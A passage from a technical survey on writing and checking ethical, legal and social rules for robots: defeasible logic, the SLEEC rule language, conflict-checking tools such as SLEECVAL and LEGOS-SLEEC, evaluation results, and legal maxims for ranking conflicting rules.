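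Some sets of defaults have no right scenario. Suppose an author writes Privacy so that it is triggered when the user would be exposed, meaning that the user is undressed and the robot is to open the curtains. If the robot accepts Request, the user would be exposed, so Privacy is triggered and defeats Request. If the robot drops Request, the user would not be exposed, so Privacy is not triggered, nothing defeats Request, and the robot should accept it again. An author can avoid this circle by making the exception depend on whether the user is undressed, which doesn't depend on what the robot decides.

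### Turning a chain into separate rules

An author can rewrite a single "unless" chain as rules with priorities. Take a chain with trigger C0, default response O0, and exceptions C1 and C2 with responses O1 and O2. If the responses alternate between an act and its opposite, as they do for the curtains apart from the explanation, three rules are enough:

- C0 ⇒O O0
- C0, C1 ⇒O O1
- C0, C2 ⇒O O2

Each later rule outranks the earlier ones, as in the left-grouped reading that the York tools use. In the right-nested reading of Troquard and colleagues, C1 is also a condition of the third rule.

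Other responses need defeater rules as well. The firefighting drone's Rule4, with its exceptions for a person nearby and for temperatures above 35 degrees, becomes:

```
u1   cameraStart ⇒O soundAlarm
u2   cameraStart, personNearby ⇒O goHome
e1   cameraStart, personNearby ~> ¬soundAlarm
e2   cameraStart, hot ~> ¬goHome
e3   cameraStart, hot ~> ¬soundAlarm
```

All five rules give the left-grouped reading. Without e3, they give the right-nested one, in which the alarm must sound on a hot day with nobody around. This choice is harder to overlook when writing separate rules than when writing "unless" clauses, because the writer has to include e3 or leave it out.

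Rewriting an exception as a defeater rule can also block other rules, because a defeater opposes a conclusion whatever rule it comes from. Getir Yaman and colleagues assume that the drone's alarm also sounds when its battery runs low. If a separate rule requires this, e3 also blocks that duty when the camera starts on a hot day, unless the battery rule outranks e3. In the original chain, the temperature exception affects only Rule4. Similarly, if a user on the fifth floor asks the robot to close the curtains while it is dressing them, d1 blocks the duty created by the request. Horty's exclusion applies to a particular default, so it is closer to a bare "unless".

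The rewriting also covers only rules without deadlines, because in these versions none of the three logics has an equivalent of "within".

An author who turns separate rules into chains has to copy every general exception into each chain, then find every copy if, say, the privacy law changes. A chain also puts its exceptions in a single order, which doesn't suit cases where several reasons together defeat the opposing ones. Suppose the user's request and a doctor's advice to get daylight are reasons to open the curtains, while heat and a sleeping roommate are reasons not to. The request outranks the heat, and the advice outranks the roommate's sleep. Four short rules and two priorities express this. In a chain, the author would have to work out the winning combinations and write them as conditions, such as "unless the roommate is asleep and there is no medical advice".

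A chain is still easier for people to read, but a computer needs neither format. An "unless" chain compiles into plain conditionals, and Antoniou and colleagues show how to translate rules with priorities into rules without them. For each rule, the translation adds statements about whether a stronger rule has overruled it. In the version of their logic without duties, the three curtain rules and two priorities become sixteen rules. They conclude that priorities add nothing to what the logic can express, but let people write it more naturally.

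### Adding an exception later

Laws often state exceptions apart from the rules they limit. Section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 forbids people to engage in credit activities without a licence, then lists further exceptions to the ban. Governatori and colleagues formalise the ban as one rule and add a second, higher-priority rule that permits these activities with a licence. Each listed exception could be another such permission. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) also recommends defeasible rules and defeaters as a natural way to represent exceptions and exceptions to exceptions. A lawyer can then check each provision against its own formal rule and add an exception without changing the rule for the ban.

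The laws of Waldner and colleagues have the same structure. A green sign permits the cube to enter the centre cell, and this permission outranks the ban. In the runs where the robot planned only moves that it predicted to be legal, it moved the cube into the centre at 7.4% of the opportunities when the ban was in force, and at 53.5% when the sign was green. The ban appears twice in the laws, once on its own and once with a duty to leave the cell after a breach, so Waldner and colleagues had to state two priorities for one exception. Without the second priority, the other copy of the ban would have blocked the permission.

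Waldner and colleagues also added a law while the robot was working. At the third time step of each of 400 runs, they turned the sign white and inserted a rule requiring the cube to return to its starting cell, without editing any existing rules. The cube was in the centre then in 152 runs. In 112 of these it had been there under a green sign, so the change put a law-abiding robot in breach. Following the duty to leave the cell, the cube was out by the next time step in 114 of the 152 runs, and it returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400. A lawyer can add a rule without editing the others, but someone still has to consider robots that are partway through a task when the rule takes effect.

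### Is the SLEEC language a defeasible logic?

Getir Yaman and colleagues write that their language "supports the use of defeasible logic", and cite Horty's book. Troquard and colleagues translate the same kind of rule into classical logic, which has no defeasible rules. Both descriptions are partly right. It helps to look separately at new facts, new rules and the programs that apply them.

Within one SLEEC rule, an author can state a default first and then the measures that override it, as Getir Yaman and colleagues intend, and can add another exception at the end without rewriting the earlier lines. But their formal definition has no equivalent of the proof procedure of defeasible logic. The robot reads its measures before it draws a conclusion, so it never has to withdraw one, and Troquard and colleagues can turn the rule into conditionals without losing anything.

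In defeasible logic, adding r2 and its priority to r1 removes the duty to open the curtains for an undressed user. The SLEEC language behaves like classical logic between rules, so a robot has to obey every rule in the set. The grammar that Getir Yaman and colleagues published has no way to rank one rule above another, so a separate privacy rule would clash with the request rule instead of limiting it. In the conditionals of Troquard and colleagues, too, an extra rule can add duties but never remove them.

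The programs that Troquard and colleagues wrote to apply their rules depart further from classical logic than their translation does. They used Prolog and answer set programming, two ways of writing programs as logical rules. In both, "not dressed" means that the program cannot establish that the user is dressed. Given only a request, the program derives that the robot ought not to open the curtains. If somebody then adds the fact that the user is dressed, the program drops this conclusion and derives that the robot ought to open them. This non-monotonic reasoning depends on how the program treats missing information.

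The choice of logic also affects how hard the reasoning can get. Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given duty is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every possible set. Governatori and colleagues show that in their logic the time grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set, and *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* gives the same result for the version without duties. One reason for the gap is that classical logic allows reasoning by cases. If the robot knows that a highly distressed user has asked it to open the curtains, but doesn't know whether the user is dressed, the classical translation still implies a duty to open them, because the duty holds either way. The number of combinations can grow very quickly with the number of unknown facts. Defeasible logic doesn't use reasoning by cases, so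 it is faster but misses some conclusions.

The difference in speed hardly matters for a robot that has read all its measures, because it only has to check which conditions are true. In the simulation by Waldner and colleagues, legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning each action took 12.5 seconds.

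## How are conflicts between rules found?

Lawyers, carers and engineers who write rules for the same robot can contradict each other without noticing. A conflict may appear only when two or three rules combine with a particular order of events, so researchers have built programs to find them. The main ones are SLEECVAL (from York), LEGOS-SLEEC (from Toronto) and SLEECinFRET. They define a conflict differently, so a set of rules can pass one program's check and fail another's.

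### When "must" and "must not" are unrelated symbols

A program that looks for conflicts can use only the symbols in the rules. In the window rule that Mirani and colleagues wrote for a nursing-home robot, `open_window` and `do_not_open_window` are unrelated variables. Suppose the nursing home adds a rule that the robot must open the window when it detects smoke. If an undressed user asks for an open window while there is smoke, the window rule requires `do_not_open_window` and the smoke rule requires `open_window`. Any human reader would notice the contradiction, but a solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true, sets both variables to true and reports no problem.

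The author has to add the missing fact as an axiom, a formula that must always hold:

`!(open_window & do_not_open_window)`

No values now satisfy the rules in the smoke case, so the solver reports a conflict. The published example has no such axiom and doesn't need one, because its conflict is between `open_window` and `!open_window`. Anyone who extends the example should add the axiom first.

In the SLEEC language, `not OpenCurtain` refers to the same event as `OpenCurtain`, so checkers for that language link the two automatically. They don't link events with different names. If a lawyer's rule forbids `OpenCurtain` and a carer's rule requires `CurtainsOpened`, the checkers find no conflict between the two rules. They also don't treat `OpenCurtain` and `CloseCurtain` as opposites, because a robot required to do both within two minutes can comply by opening the curtains and closing them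 again.

### Checking rules in pairs

SLEECVAL compares two rules at a time. It runs their tock-CSP processes in parallel, so an event in both rules can happen only when both processes allow it. FDR, a model checker, then explores every state the pair can reach. According to Getir Yaman and colleagues, two rules do not conflict if, after any sequence of events that both allow, some event other than a tick of the clock can still follow.

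In an example from Feng and colleagues, one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes when a dressed user asks, and another forbids it to open them within 40 minutes of any request. When a dressed user asks, the processes representing both rules start. After 1,800 ticks (30 minutes), the first process allows no more time to pass until the curtains open, but the second doesn't allow them to open until tick 2,400 (40 minutes). Nothing can happen, which computer scientists call a deadlock.

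Rules with different triggers can also deadlock. Getir Yaman and colleagues require their firefighting drone to fly home within a minute if its battery becomes critical and the temperature is below 25 degrees. Another rule forbids it to fly home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm. FDR produces this counterexample:

- at second 0, the battery becomes critical and the temperature is 20 degrees;
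- at second 13, the drone sounds its alarm;
- at second 60, the drone must leave under the first rule and must not leave under the second.

A drone that left within the first 13 seconds would have obeyed both rules. SLEECVAL still reports the pair as a conflict, because its definition requires only one sequence of events that obeys both rules but leads to a point where obeying both is no longer possible.

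Two rules can conflict even without a deadline or a ban. In another example, a drone's battery becomes critical at 33 degrees with a person nearby. One rule requires the drone to go home, and the other requires it to sound its alarm. The rules conflict, although the drone could apparently do both, because each rule mentions the other's event in one of its exceptions, and a York process that is waiting for one of its events refuses the rest. Each rule blocks what the other requires, so time passes with the drone unable to do either. In the trace semantics of Feng and colleagues, both events can happen at the same moment, so these rules do not conflict. A rule author who gets such a conflict report should check whether the two acts exclude each other.

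The York definition also misses some clashes, because it requires only that something can still happen. In Getir Yaman and colleagues' rules for a dressing robot, the robot must call support within a minute of a fall if the user assents. Another rule gives the user two minutes to agree to another try after the robot abandons the dressing. If the user doesn't agree, the robot must then call support. Under the York semantics, the robot may not call during those two minutes. So if the user falls while dressing, assents to a call, and doesn't agree to try again, the robot cannot obey both rules.

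Getir Yaman and colleagues nevertheless describe this pair as free of conflict, apparently because the user could always still agree, and the second rule would then no longer restrict the robot. They found the problem only when they checked a model of the robot's software against the rules. A domain expert then judged the software's one-minute deadline too strict. Relaxing it in the software alone would break the rule about falls, which sets the same limit.

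When two rules don't conflict, SLEECVAL checks whether either is redundant. A rule that allows every behaviour the other allows adds nothing, so the rules' author can delete it. Because SLEECVAL compares rules in pairs, it cannot find a rule that only two others together make redundant. FDR also needs a finite range for every number. Getir Yaman and colleagues give 0 to 35 as an example, but for a temperature, that range would leave out every case in which the drone's exception for heat above 35 degrees applies.

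### Checking the whole set at once

LEGOS-SLEEC takes all the rules together. It represents each occurrence of an event as an object with a time, and translates the rules into statements of first-order logic about these objects. The 30-minute curtain rule becomes, in words:

> For every OpenCurtainRequest at a time s when the user is not undressed, there is an OpenCurtain at some time from s to s + 30.

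A solver then searches for events and measure values that make all the statements true. If it finds some, they form a trace. Because the deadline is a number in an inequality, the solver doesn't need to step through 1,800 ticks. This translation needs a linking axiom of its own, which requires all readings of the measures at one moment to agree. Without it, the solver could treat a user as dressed for one rule and undressed for another at the same time.

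Feng and colleagues define five kinds of finding, and the program searches for a different trace for each:

| Finding | What the solver looks for | The finding holds if |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | A trace that obeys every rule and in which this rule's trigger occurs | There is none |
| Situational conflict | A past without violations in which the rule's trigger occurs but its response is blocked | There is one |
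| Redundancy | A trace that obeys all the other rules and breaks this one | There is none |
| Over-restrictive rules | A trace that obeys every rule and contains a behaviour the robot needs | There is none |
| Insufficient rules | A trace that obeys every rule and contains a behaviour the authors want to prevent | There is one |

If the solver finds a trace, LEGOS-SLEEC displays it. If the search fails, the solver produces a proof that no trace exists, and LEGOS-SLEEC highlights the parts of the rules that the proof depends on. For a situational conflict, LEGOS-SLEEC does both, showing the rule author the circumstances and the clauses that clash in them.

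"Open within 30 minutes" and "do not open within 40 minutes" produce a vacuous conflict. If a dressed user asks at minute 0, the first rule requires the curtains to open by minute 30 and the second requires them to stay closed through minute 40, so the robot cannot obey both. The rules are still consistent, because a robot can obey both if no dressed user ever asks. A simple consistency test would therefore miss the conflict, so the program adds a statement that the trigger occurs.

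A rule has a vacuous conflict when every situation that triggers it leads to a clash. This is true of the 30-minute rule but not of the ban. A request from an undressed user triggers the ban but not the 30-minute rule, so the robot can obey the ban in that case. The ban has only a situational conflict, which arises when the user is dressed.

### Clashes that depend on timing

A rule has a situational conflict if it can be triggered when the robot has broken no rule so far but will have to break one whatever it does next. In an assistive-robot example from *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), the smoke alarm goes off while a person is on the floor and does not consent to an emergency call. One rule then blocks what another requires.

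Feng and colleagues use a pair of curtain rules to show how timing can create a conflict:

```
when SupportCalled then OpenCurtain within 40 minutes
when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed
     then not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
```

The second rule is artificial, since it forbids the robot from doing what a dressed user has just asked for. Suppose the robot calls support at minute 1, and a dressed user asks for open curtains at minute 11, before the robot has opened them. The first rule gives the robot until minute 41 to open them. But the request triggers the second rule, which forbids opening them until minute 41, so the robot can no longer meet its deadline.

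The timeline shows this request and two earlier ones. The equals signs mark the period in which the robot has to open the curtains, and the crosses mark each ban:

```
minute            0    5    10   15   20   25   30   35   40   45
must open          =========================================
ban from minute 11           xxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxx
ban from minute 5      xxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxx
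ban from minute 0 xxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxx
```

If the request comes at minute 5, the ban ends at minute 35 and the robot has about six minutes left to open the curtains. If it comes at minute 0, before the call to support, the robot has about eleven minutes. The rules clash only if the request comes from minute 11 to minute 41 and the curtains have not yet opened. A robot that opens them at minute 8 has already done its duty, so the later ban does not conflict with it. The exact boundary depends on the program. In the York semantics, a ban no longer applies at its last instant, so a request at exactly minute 11 still leaves the robot a moment to comply.

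A full search for situational conflicts would have to find a past from which every possible future breaks a rule. That is harder than finding a single trace, so LEGOS-SLEEC instead looks for a response that is already blocked when its rule applies. A duty is blocked if a ban on the same event lasts at least until the duty's deadline. A ban is blocked if the robot already has a duty whose deadline falls before the ban ends. If a duty has an "otherwise" clause, the fallback must be blocked too, because the robot could use it instead.

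Feng and colleagues prove that every conflict found in this way is real, but they acknowledge that the method misses some. Suppose a user asks at minute 0 for open curtains and for help with dressing, and the robot has these rules:

- after a request for open curtains, open them within 5 minutes;
- after a request for open curtains, do not open them within 2 minutes;
- after a request for dressing, start within 2 minutes;
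- after starting to dress the user, do not open the curtains within 5 minutes.

The robot has to open the curtains after minute 2 and by minute 5. It also has to start dressing the user by minute 2, which triggers a ban on opening the curtains for that whole period. It is therefore certain from minute 0 that the robot will break a rule, but no response is blocked until the dressing starts, because the ban begins only then. The method detects the clash at that later moment, but it doesn't identify that failure was already certain when the two requests were made.

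### Superfluous, over-strict and insufficient rules

A rule is redundant if removing it would not allow the robot to do anything new. Feng and colleagues' 30-minute curtain rule is redundant because their two signalling rules already make the robot signal at once and open the curtains within 20 minutes of signalling.

If somebody changes the 20 minutes to 40, the 30-minute rule becomes necessary again. A robot could then signal at minute 0 and open the curtains at minute 35, which obeys both signalling rules but breaks the 30-minute rule. If an author had already deleted that rule as redundant, the remaining rules would allow the delay. Deleting a redundant rule is safe only while the other rules stay the same, so authors should run the check again after changing a deadline.

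Redundancy isn't always a mistake. Getir Yaman and colleagues note that a redundant rule may help people understand what the other rules imply. But when two rules state the same duty, editing only one can make them inconsistent.

Rules can also be consistent with each other and still defeat the robot's purpose. Feng and colleagues describe a robot that must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. Its purpose includes staying with the user for at least 30 minutes after a fall. Even if it waits as long as the rules allow, it calls at minute 10 and must leave by minute 25, so the rules are over-restrictive. The program detects this only if somebody has written down the purpose as a statement that begins with "exists" and describes something that should be possible.

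Authors write a concern, meaning a behaviour they want to prevent, in the same form. For the curtain rule, it might be:

```
exists OpenCurtainRequest and underDressed
       while OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
```

Suppose the only rule is "open the curtains within 30 minutes when asked, unless the user is undressed". The exception cancels the duty when the user is undressed but doesn't forbid anything. The solver therefore finds a trace in which an undressed user asks and the robot opens the curtains. The program then reports that the rules are insufficient, and the author can respond by adding a ban to the exception.

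This check could have caught a more serious fault in the dressing robot's rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the robot must call support after a fall, and that it needs the user's assent unless there is an emergency. They write the rule as:

```
when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 1 minutes
     unless not assentToSupportCalls
     unless emergency
```

In their language, stacked exceptions group to the left, so an emergency cancels the duty to call support altogether. The rule went through their conflict and redundancy checks, and their model of the robot satisfied it, but none of these checks tests whether a rule matches its author's intention. LEGOS-SLEEC would find this mismatch only if someone had thought of, and written down, the concern that a user falls in an emergency and the robot doesn't call support.

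### Rules that no robot can always obey

SLEECinFRET uses a test called realizability. A set of rules is realizable if some system could obey all of them whatever inputs its surroundings supply. For a care robot, the weather and the user's requests are inputs, while opening a window is an action the robot controls.

Mirani and colleagues illustrate the test with the nursing-home robot. One requirement covers cold weather:

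`whenever temperature_below_freezing Component shall satisfy !open_window`

The other is the SLEEC rule that the robot opens the window when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it must not. These requirements are consistent because the robot can obey them all on a warm day. But when a dressed user asks on a freezing day, one requires `open_window` and the other requires `!open_window`. The robot can't control the temperature or the user, so the rules are unrealizable. The program reports this case as a counterexample.

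Realizability also takes account of what a robot can do to avoid a conflict, which the York deadlock check does not. The drone in the earlier example must fly home within a minute when its battery becomes critical, but not within five minutes of sounding its alarm. If these are its only two rules, it can obey both forever by never sounding the alarm, so the pair is realizable, although SLEECVAL reports a conflict. The rules become unrealizable if we add a third, that the drone must sound its alarm within two seconds when its camera starts near a person. An operator can start the camera near a person and the battery can become critical ten seconds later, and then the drone cannot obey all three rules.

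Mirani and colleagues offer what they call a quick fix for the window rule. They add the weather to its trigger, so that a request sets the rule off only when the temperature is not below freezing. The new version passes the test, but the added condition applies to the whole rule, including the exception for privacy. The table shows what the requirements demand when the user asks:

| Situation | Before the repair | After the repair |
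|---|---|---|
| Warm, dressed | `open_window` | `open_window` |
| Warm, undressed | `do_not_open_window` | `do_not_open_window` |
| Freezing, dressed | `open_window` and `!open_window` | `!open_window` |
| Freezing, undressed | `do_not_open_window` and `!open_window` | `!open_window` |

In the last row, the repair removes the explicit duty to protect the user's privacy. Whether that matters depends on what `!open_window` means. If it forbids the robot to open the window, the window still stays shut, but only because of the cold. But according to Mirani and colleagues, the nursing home's norm is that there cannot be an obligation to open the window in the cold. On that reading, `!open_window` only removes a duty, so after the repair the robot would be allowed to open the window in front of an undressed user whenever it was freezing.

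It is safer to limit only the duty to open the window and leave the privacy rule alone:

```
if user_asks & !user_undressed & !temperature_below_freezing
   then open_window
if user_asks & user_undressed then do_not_open_window
```

This version is also realizable, and it keeps the privacy duty whatever the weather. Testing only for realizability would not show that it is better. SLEECinFRET can generate test cases from the rules (13 for the repaired example), but it does not check for redundant or insufficient rules. The insufficiency check in LEGOS-SLEEC could have revealed the lost duty if the rules' author had written down the privacy concern.

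### What the checkers found in practice

Feng and colleagues did the largest evaluation, collecting 233 rules for nine systems, including the cooking robot, a robot that helps people dress, a drone that looks for tree diseases, a hospital triage system and a driver-attention monitor. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules in small teams and reviewed them by hand. The experts then met the developers of LEGOS-SLEEC for one session on each system, ran the program and decided which of its findings were genuine.

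| Finding | Genuine | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Over-restrictive rules | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficient rules | 38 | 6 |

The genuine findings in this table add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62 and its account of the repairs covers 63. Kolyakov and colleagues later give 40 for what appears to be the same set of rules. The exact total is unclear, but more than half of the problems were gaps in the rules, and the teams had probably removed the obvious contradictions during their own review.

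The situational conflicts are the best argument for using a program, because a human reviewer would have had to think of the combination of rules and measures behind each one. Each conflict involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 measures the robot could read.

All six false alarms came from concerns that the authors had worded too broadly. Some cases took discussion, for example about whether it is bad to let patients disconnect the sensors that track their health. A solver can find a trace in which a patient disconnects them, but people have to decide whether the rules should prevent it.

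The number of exceptions did not predict the number of conflicts. The dressing robot had 39 exceptions in 31 rules but only one situational conflict. The driver-monitoring system had three exceptions in 28 rules and eight situational conflicts. It also had both of the over-restrictive findings. Perhaps authors who write many exceptions have already settled many of their conflicts. Nine systems are too few to establish this, and the systems differ in other ways.

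The findings were judged by co-authors who had written the rules but had not developed the method. The study also provides little evidence about what the program missed, because nobody planted known conflicts in the rules to see how many it would find. The only check for missed conflicts was a comparison with an older program, which confirmed that there were no vacuous conflicts.

Getir Yaman and colleagues worked with five experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology to test SLEECVAL on two systems, a firefighting drone and a dressing robot. They combined 13 rules from the experts with four of their own for the drone, and 14 rules from the experts with seven synthetic ones for the robot.

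| System | Rules | Conflicting pairs | Redundancies | Rules after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting drone | 17 | 8 | 22 | 9 |
| Dressing robot | 21 | 3 | 6 | 16 |

The experts accepted every finding as genuine. They and the researchers also searched by hand for problems the program had missed, and the paper reports none. The drone had so many redundant rules because it could do only a few things, which led different experts to write similar rules for it. The dressing robot's conflicts arose mainly because experts had written the same rule with different names for the robot's capabilities. In those cases the experts had never disagreed about what the robot should do, so they deleted one of the two rules. Agreeing on a shared list of events and measures before writing rules would probably prevent many such findings.

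The two programs differ greatly in speed. LEGOS-SLEEC took less than 50 seconds for each of its nine systems on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. SLEECVAL needed up to 38 minutes for a set of 21 dressing-robot rules on a large server. It had to compare only 49 of the 210 possible pairs of rules, because the other pairs had no event in common. But each extra second in a deadline adds a tick to the process, with its own combinations of measure values. When Getir Yaman and colleagues made all the deadlines eight times longer, the redundancy check on the full set failed to finish within six hours. The experiments suggest that SLEECVAL is poorly suited to rules with long deadlines, but they don't give an exact speed ratio between the programs because they used different rules and machines.

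SLEECVAL's users liked seeing two rules at a time and found a large set overwhelming, but they wanted better explanations of each conflict. Kolyakov and colleagues worked on the same problem for LEGOS-SLEEC. The first version displayed the value of every measure at every moment, while the new one displays only the measures in the conflicting rules. On one system, this reduced the display from 15 values to the three that people needed.

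A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor tried both versions. All four understood and resolved situational conflicts 23% to 60% faster with the new version. However, each person used the two versions on different systems, and the new version also completed code automatically, so the clearer display may not account for the whole gain. For insufficient rules, the new version also lists the existing rules that mention the events in the concern. This helped when the list had three rules, but a list of nine was not much better than reading the whole set.

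In the study by Feng and colleagues, 60% of the repairs added a rule, 23% refined an existing one, 10% deleted a rule and 7% merged rules. The program located each problem but left the choice of repair to the rule writers, who asked for a method of resolving problems and for suggested corrections.

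## Which of two conflicting rules should give way?

A checker can show that one rule requires the robot to open the curtains and another forbids it, but people still have to decide which rule should give way. Lawyers have three maxims for conflicts between laws: a more specific rule prevails over a more general one, a higher authority's rule over a lower authority's, and a later rule over an earlier one. A robot's designers can also ask which rule protects the more important value, or have the people concerned agree on an order of priority.

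### The three legal maxims

Ha-Thanh Nguyen and six co-authors note a simple case of specificity: a contract's particular rules take priority over its general ones (in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2023). People apply this by common sense, but a machine needs the order spelled out, so Nguyen and colleagues arrange a law's conditions in a tree of yes-or-no questions.

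A rule is more specific than another if it has all of the other's conditions and at least one more. "Keep the curtains closed when the user asks and is undressed" is more specific than "open the curtains when the user asks", so it takes precedence and rightly protects the user's privacy. Whoever wrote the narrower rule presumably had the special case in mind.

The result depends on the wording. If the privacy rule says only "keep the curtains closed while the user is undressed", neither rule includes all of the other's conditions, so specificity can't resolve the same conflict. A right-nested chain of exceptions avoids this problem because each line of its translation keeps the conditions that triggered the earlier exceptions.

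Specificity can also favour the wrong rule. The cooking robot must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose a carer, tired of false alarms from burnt toast, adds that if the alarm sounds while the robot is cooking, it must wait ten minutes before calling. This rule also covers real cooking fires, and it takes priority because it is more specific, so the robot waits the full ten minutes even when a pan has caught fire.

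Ranking the rules by authority gives the right answer if the smoke rule comes from fire regulations. It gives no answer when both rules have the same source, as in the original curtain rule, where one team wrote the default and its exceptions. It also requires someone to rank a care home, a resident, a relative and a manufacturer, which is harder than ranking a statute above a by-law.

If a person changes their mind, for example about when the robot should open the curtains, the later rule is usually the right one. But choosing the later rule works poorly when different people write the rules, because a visiting relative's offhand instruction would override the care home's policy.

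### When the maxims disagree

Suppose a care home adopted a policy in 2024 that curtains stay closed while a resident is undressed. In 2026 a resident tells the robot, "If I ask while I'm undressed, open them anyway." The resident's rule is later and more specific, but the home has higher authority. The robot therefore needs a way to rank the maxims that favor later rules, more specific rules and higher authority, as well as a way to rank the rules themselves.

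Lawyers usually put authority first. They also have a further maxim, that a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one, which puts specificity above recency. Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, who study the logic of legal argument, developed a logic in the 1990s in which a program can reason about such questions. In ordinary defeasible logic, the author simply lists which rule outranks which. In Prakken and Sartor's logic, a priority is a conclusion that the program derives from other rules, and those rules can conflict and have priorities too. In a simplified notation, the care home's case becomes:

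```
m1   later(resident, home)   ⇒  resident > home
m2   higher(home, resident)  ⇒  home > resident
m2 > m1
```

The program concludes that the home's policy prevails and can output the reason. An author who thinks residents should decide about their own rooms can add that as an exception to m2. But the last line also needs a justification, and so would any rule that justified it, so the author has to stop at a priority that nobody disputes or that somebody has the power to impose.

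### Values and stakeholders

The smoke rule should override the carer's toast rule, regardless of who wrote them or when, because saving a life matters more than avoiding an unnecessary visit from the fire brigade. This is the appeal of ranking rules by the values they protect. However, knowing which value a rule protects is not enough to tell how much of it is at stake. Opening the curtains while a user is undressed greatly reduces their privacy if the window faces a bus stop, but hardly at all if it faces a walled garden.

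Asking stakeholders to rank the rules settles who decides, but not what grounds they should use. It gives the people who have to live with the robot a say and leaves a record of what they agreed. But the outcome depends on who takes part, because carers, residents and fire officers might each rank the toast rule differently.

### Acting without a priority

If nobody has set a priority, the robot's behaviour depends on whether its program reasons cautiously (sceptically) or boldly (credulously).

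When an undressed user asks a cautious robot to open the curtains, the robot has no duty either way. If its software does nothing in the absence of a duty, the curtains stay closed and privacy takes priority, although nobody decided that it should. If one rule requires an emergency call and another forbids it, the same software makes no call. Combining caution with inaction always has the same effect as letting the prohibition take precedence. A car at speed has no neutral option, since continuing straight is also a choice.

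A bold robot picks one of the two conclusions and acts on it, so it always obeys one of the rules. But the logic doesn't determine which one, so the choice may depend on something as arbitrary as the order of the rules in a file. If the robot chooses again every second, it might open and close the curtains repeatedly. Its designer should at least make it keep its choice until the situation changes.

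Caution is better when the robot has time to ask the user or a carer, as it does with curtains but not with a fire.

### Repairing a conflict with "unless"

Since the SLEEC language has no ranking between rules, authors settle a conflict by rewriting one of them. The cooking robot's rules about smoke and falls, slightly simplified, are an example:

```
Smoke  when SmokeAlarm then CallSupport within 2 minutes
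Fall   when UserFallen then CallSupport within 4 minutes
       unless userResponsive and not userAssents
       then not CallSupport within 1 minutes
```

Suppose the smoke alarm goes off at 0:00. At 1:30, before the robot has called anyone, it finds the user on the floor, responsive and refusing help. `Smoke` requires a call by 2:00, but `Fall` forbids one until 2:30.

Calinescu and colleagues give the alarm priority, so `Fall` has to give way. The obvious repair is to add `unless smokeDetected` at the end of it. Since exceptions in this language group to the left, smoke then cancels the whole of `Fall`, and the robot calls by 2:00. A second look at the rules shows two remaining problems:

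- The smoke may clear at minute 1. The new exception is then false when the robot finds the user at 1:30, so the ban applies and the original conflict is back.
- The robot may call about the smoke at minute 1, and the user may collapse unconscious at 1:30 while there is still smoke in the air. The exception cancels the duty to call about the fall, and the robot has already obeyed `Smoke`, so no rule requires it to tell anyone about the fall.

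A better measure is `alarmCallDue`, which is true from when the alarm sounds until the robot has called. With `unless alarmCallDue`, the ban no longer applies in the first case, and the duty to report the fall remains in the second. The two rules can no longer block each other. But a solver may still report the old conflict unless someone encodes how `alarmCallDue` depends on the alarm and the call.

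Even this repair is not equivalent to a priority. Suppose the user falls and refuses help at minute 0, and the alarm sounds ten seconds later. The robot checked the exceptions when it found the user, before the alarm sounded, so it is still banned from calling until minute 1. It can then call before the alarm's deadline of 2:10, so the rules do not conflict, but the call is fifty seconds later than it could have been if the alarm had lifted the ban.

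The Normative Requirements Repository's *AutoCar*, a set of rules for a self-driving car, includes the corrections stakeholders made after an automatic check. Its four repairs to situational conflicts narrow a trigger or change a response, and none adds an "unless". Three of the four alter rules that an earlier repair had introduced. Two of the repairs replace `not CarDriving` with `StopAutonomousAssistance`. A checker treats `CarDriving` and `StopAutonomousAssistance` as unrelated events, so it stops reporting the conflict whether or not the car can keep driving with the assistance off.

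### How the edits add up

If p rules give reasons to open the curtains and q rules give reasons to keep them closed, up to p × q pairs can conflict. Five rules on each side make up to 25 conflicting pairs, each of which may need its own exception. Adding a sixth rule for opening the curtains can require five more exceptions. Doubling the rules on both sides quadruples the number of possible conflicts.

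Stating a priority for each pair of conflicting rules takes as many decisions, but leaves the rules unchanged. The rule writer has fewer decisions to make only if all the rules are ranked in a single list or a few levels, because each new rule then has to be placed only once.

Real sets of rules are usually far from the worst case. SLEECVAL found conflicts in only eight of the 136 possible pairs of the firefighting drone's rules. But a repair may need many copies for other reasons. To stop the car from filming people without their consent, the *AutoCar* stakeholders added the same ban twelve times, once for each triggering event. One of these twelve rules is identical to a rule they had already added for an earlier privacy concern. In a language that allowed a separate, high-ranking ban on filming without consent, a single rule would have been enough.

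### Priorities in traffic law

Traffic rules have many exceptions, and researchers have tried explicit priorities on them. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, use defeasible deontic logic, the extension of defeasible logic to norms. Queensland's Rule 140 forbids a driver to overtake unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. In their notation, with shorter names, it becomes:

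```
r140      ⇒ [F] overtake
r140exc   clearView, canOvertakeSafely ⇒ [P] overtake
r140exc > r140
```

Here `[F]` means forbidden and `[P]` permitted. The ban has no conditions, so it holds until the permission applies and overrides it.

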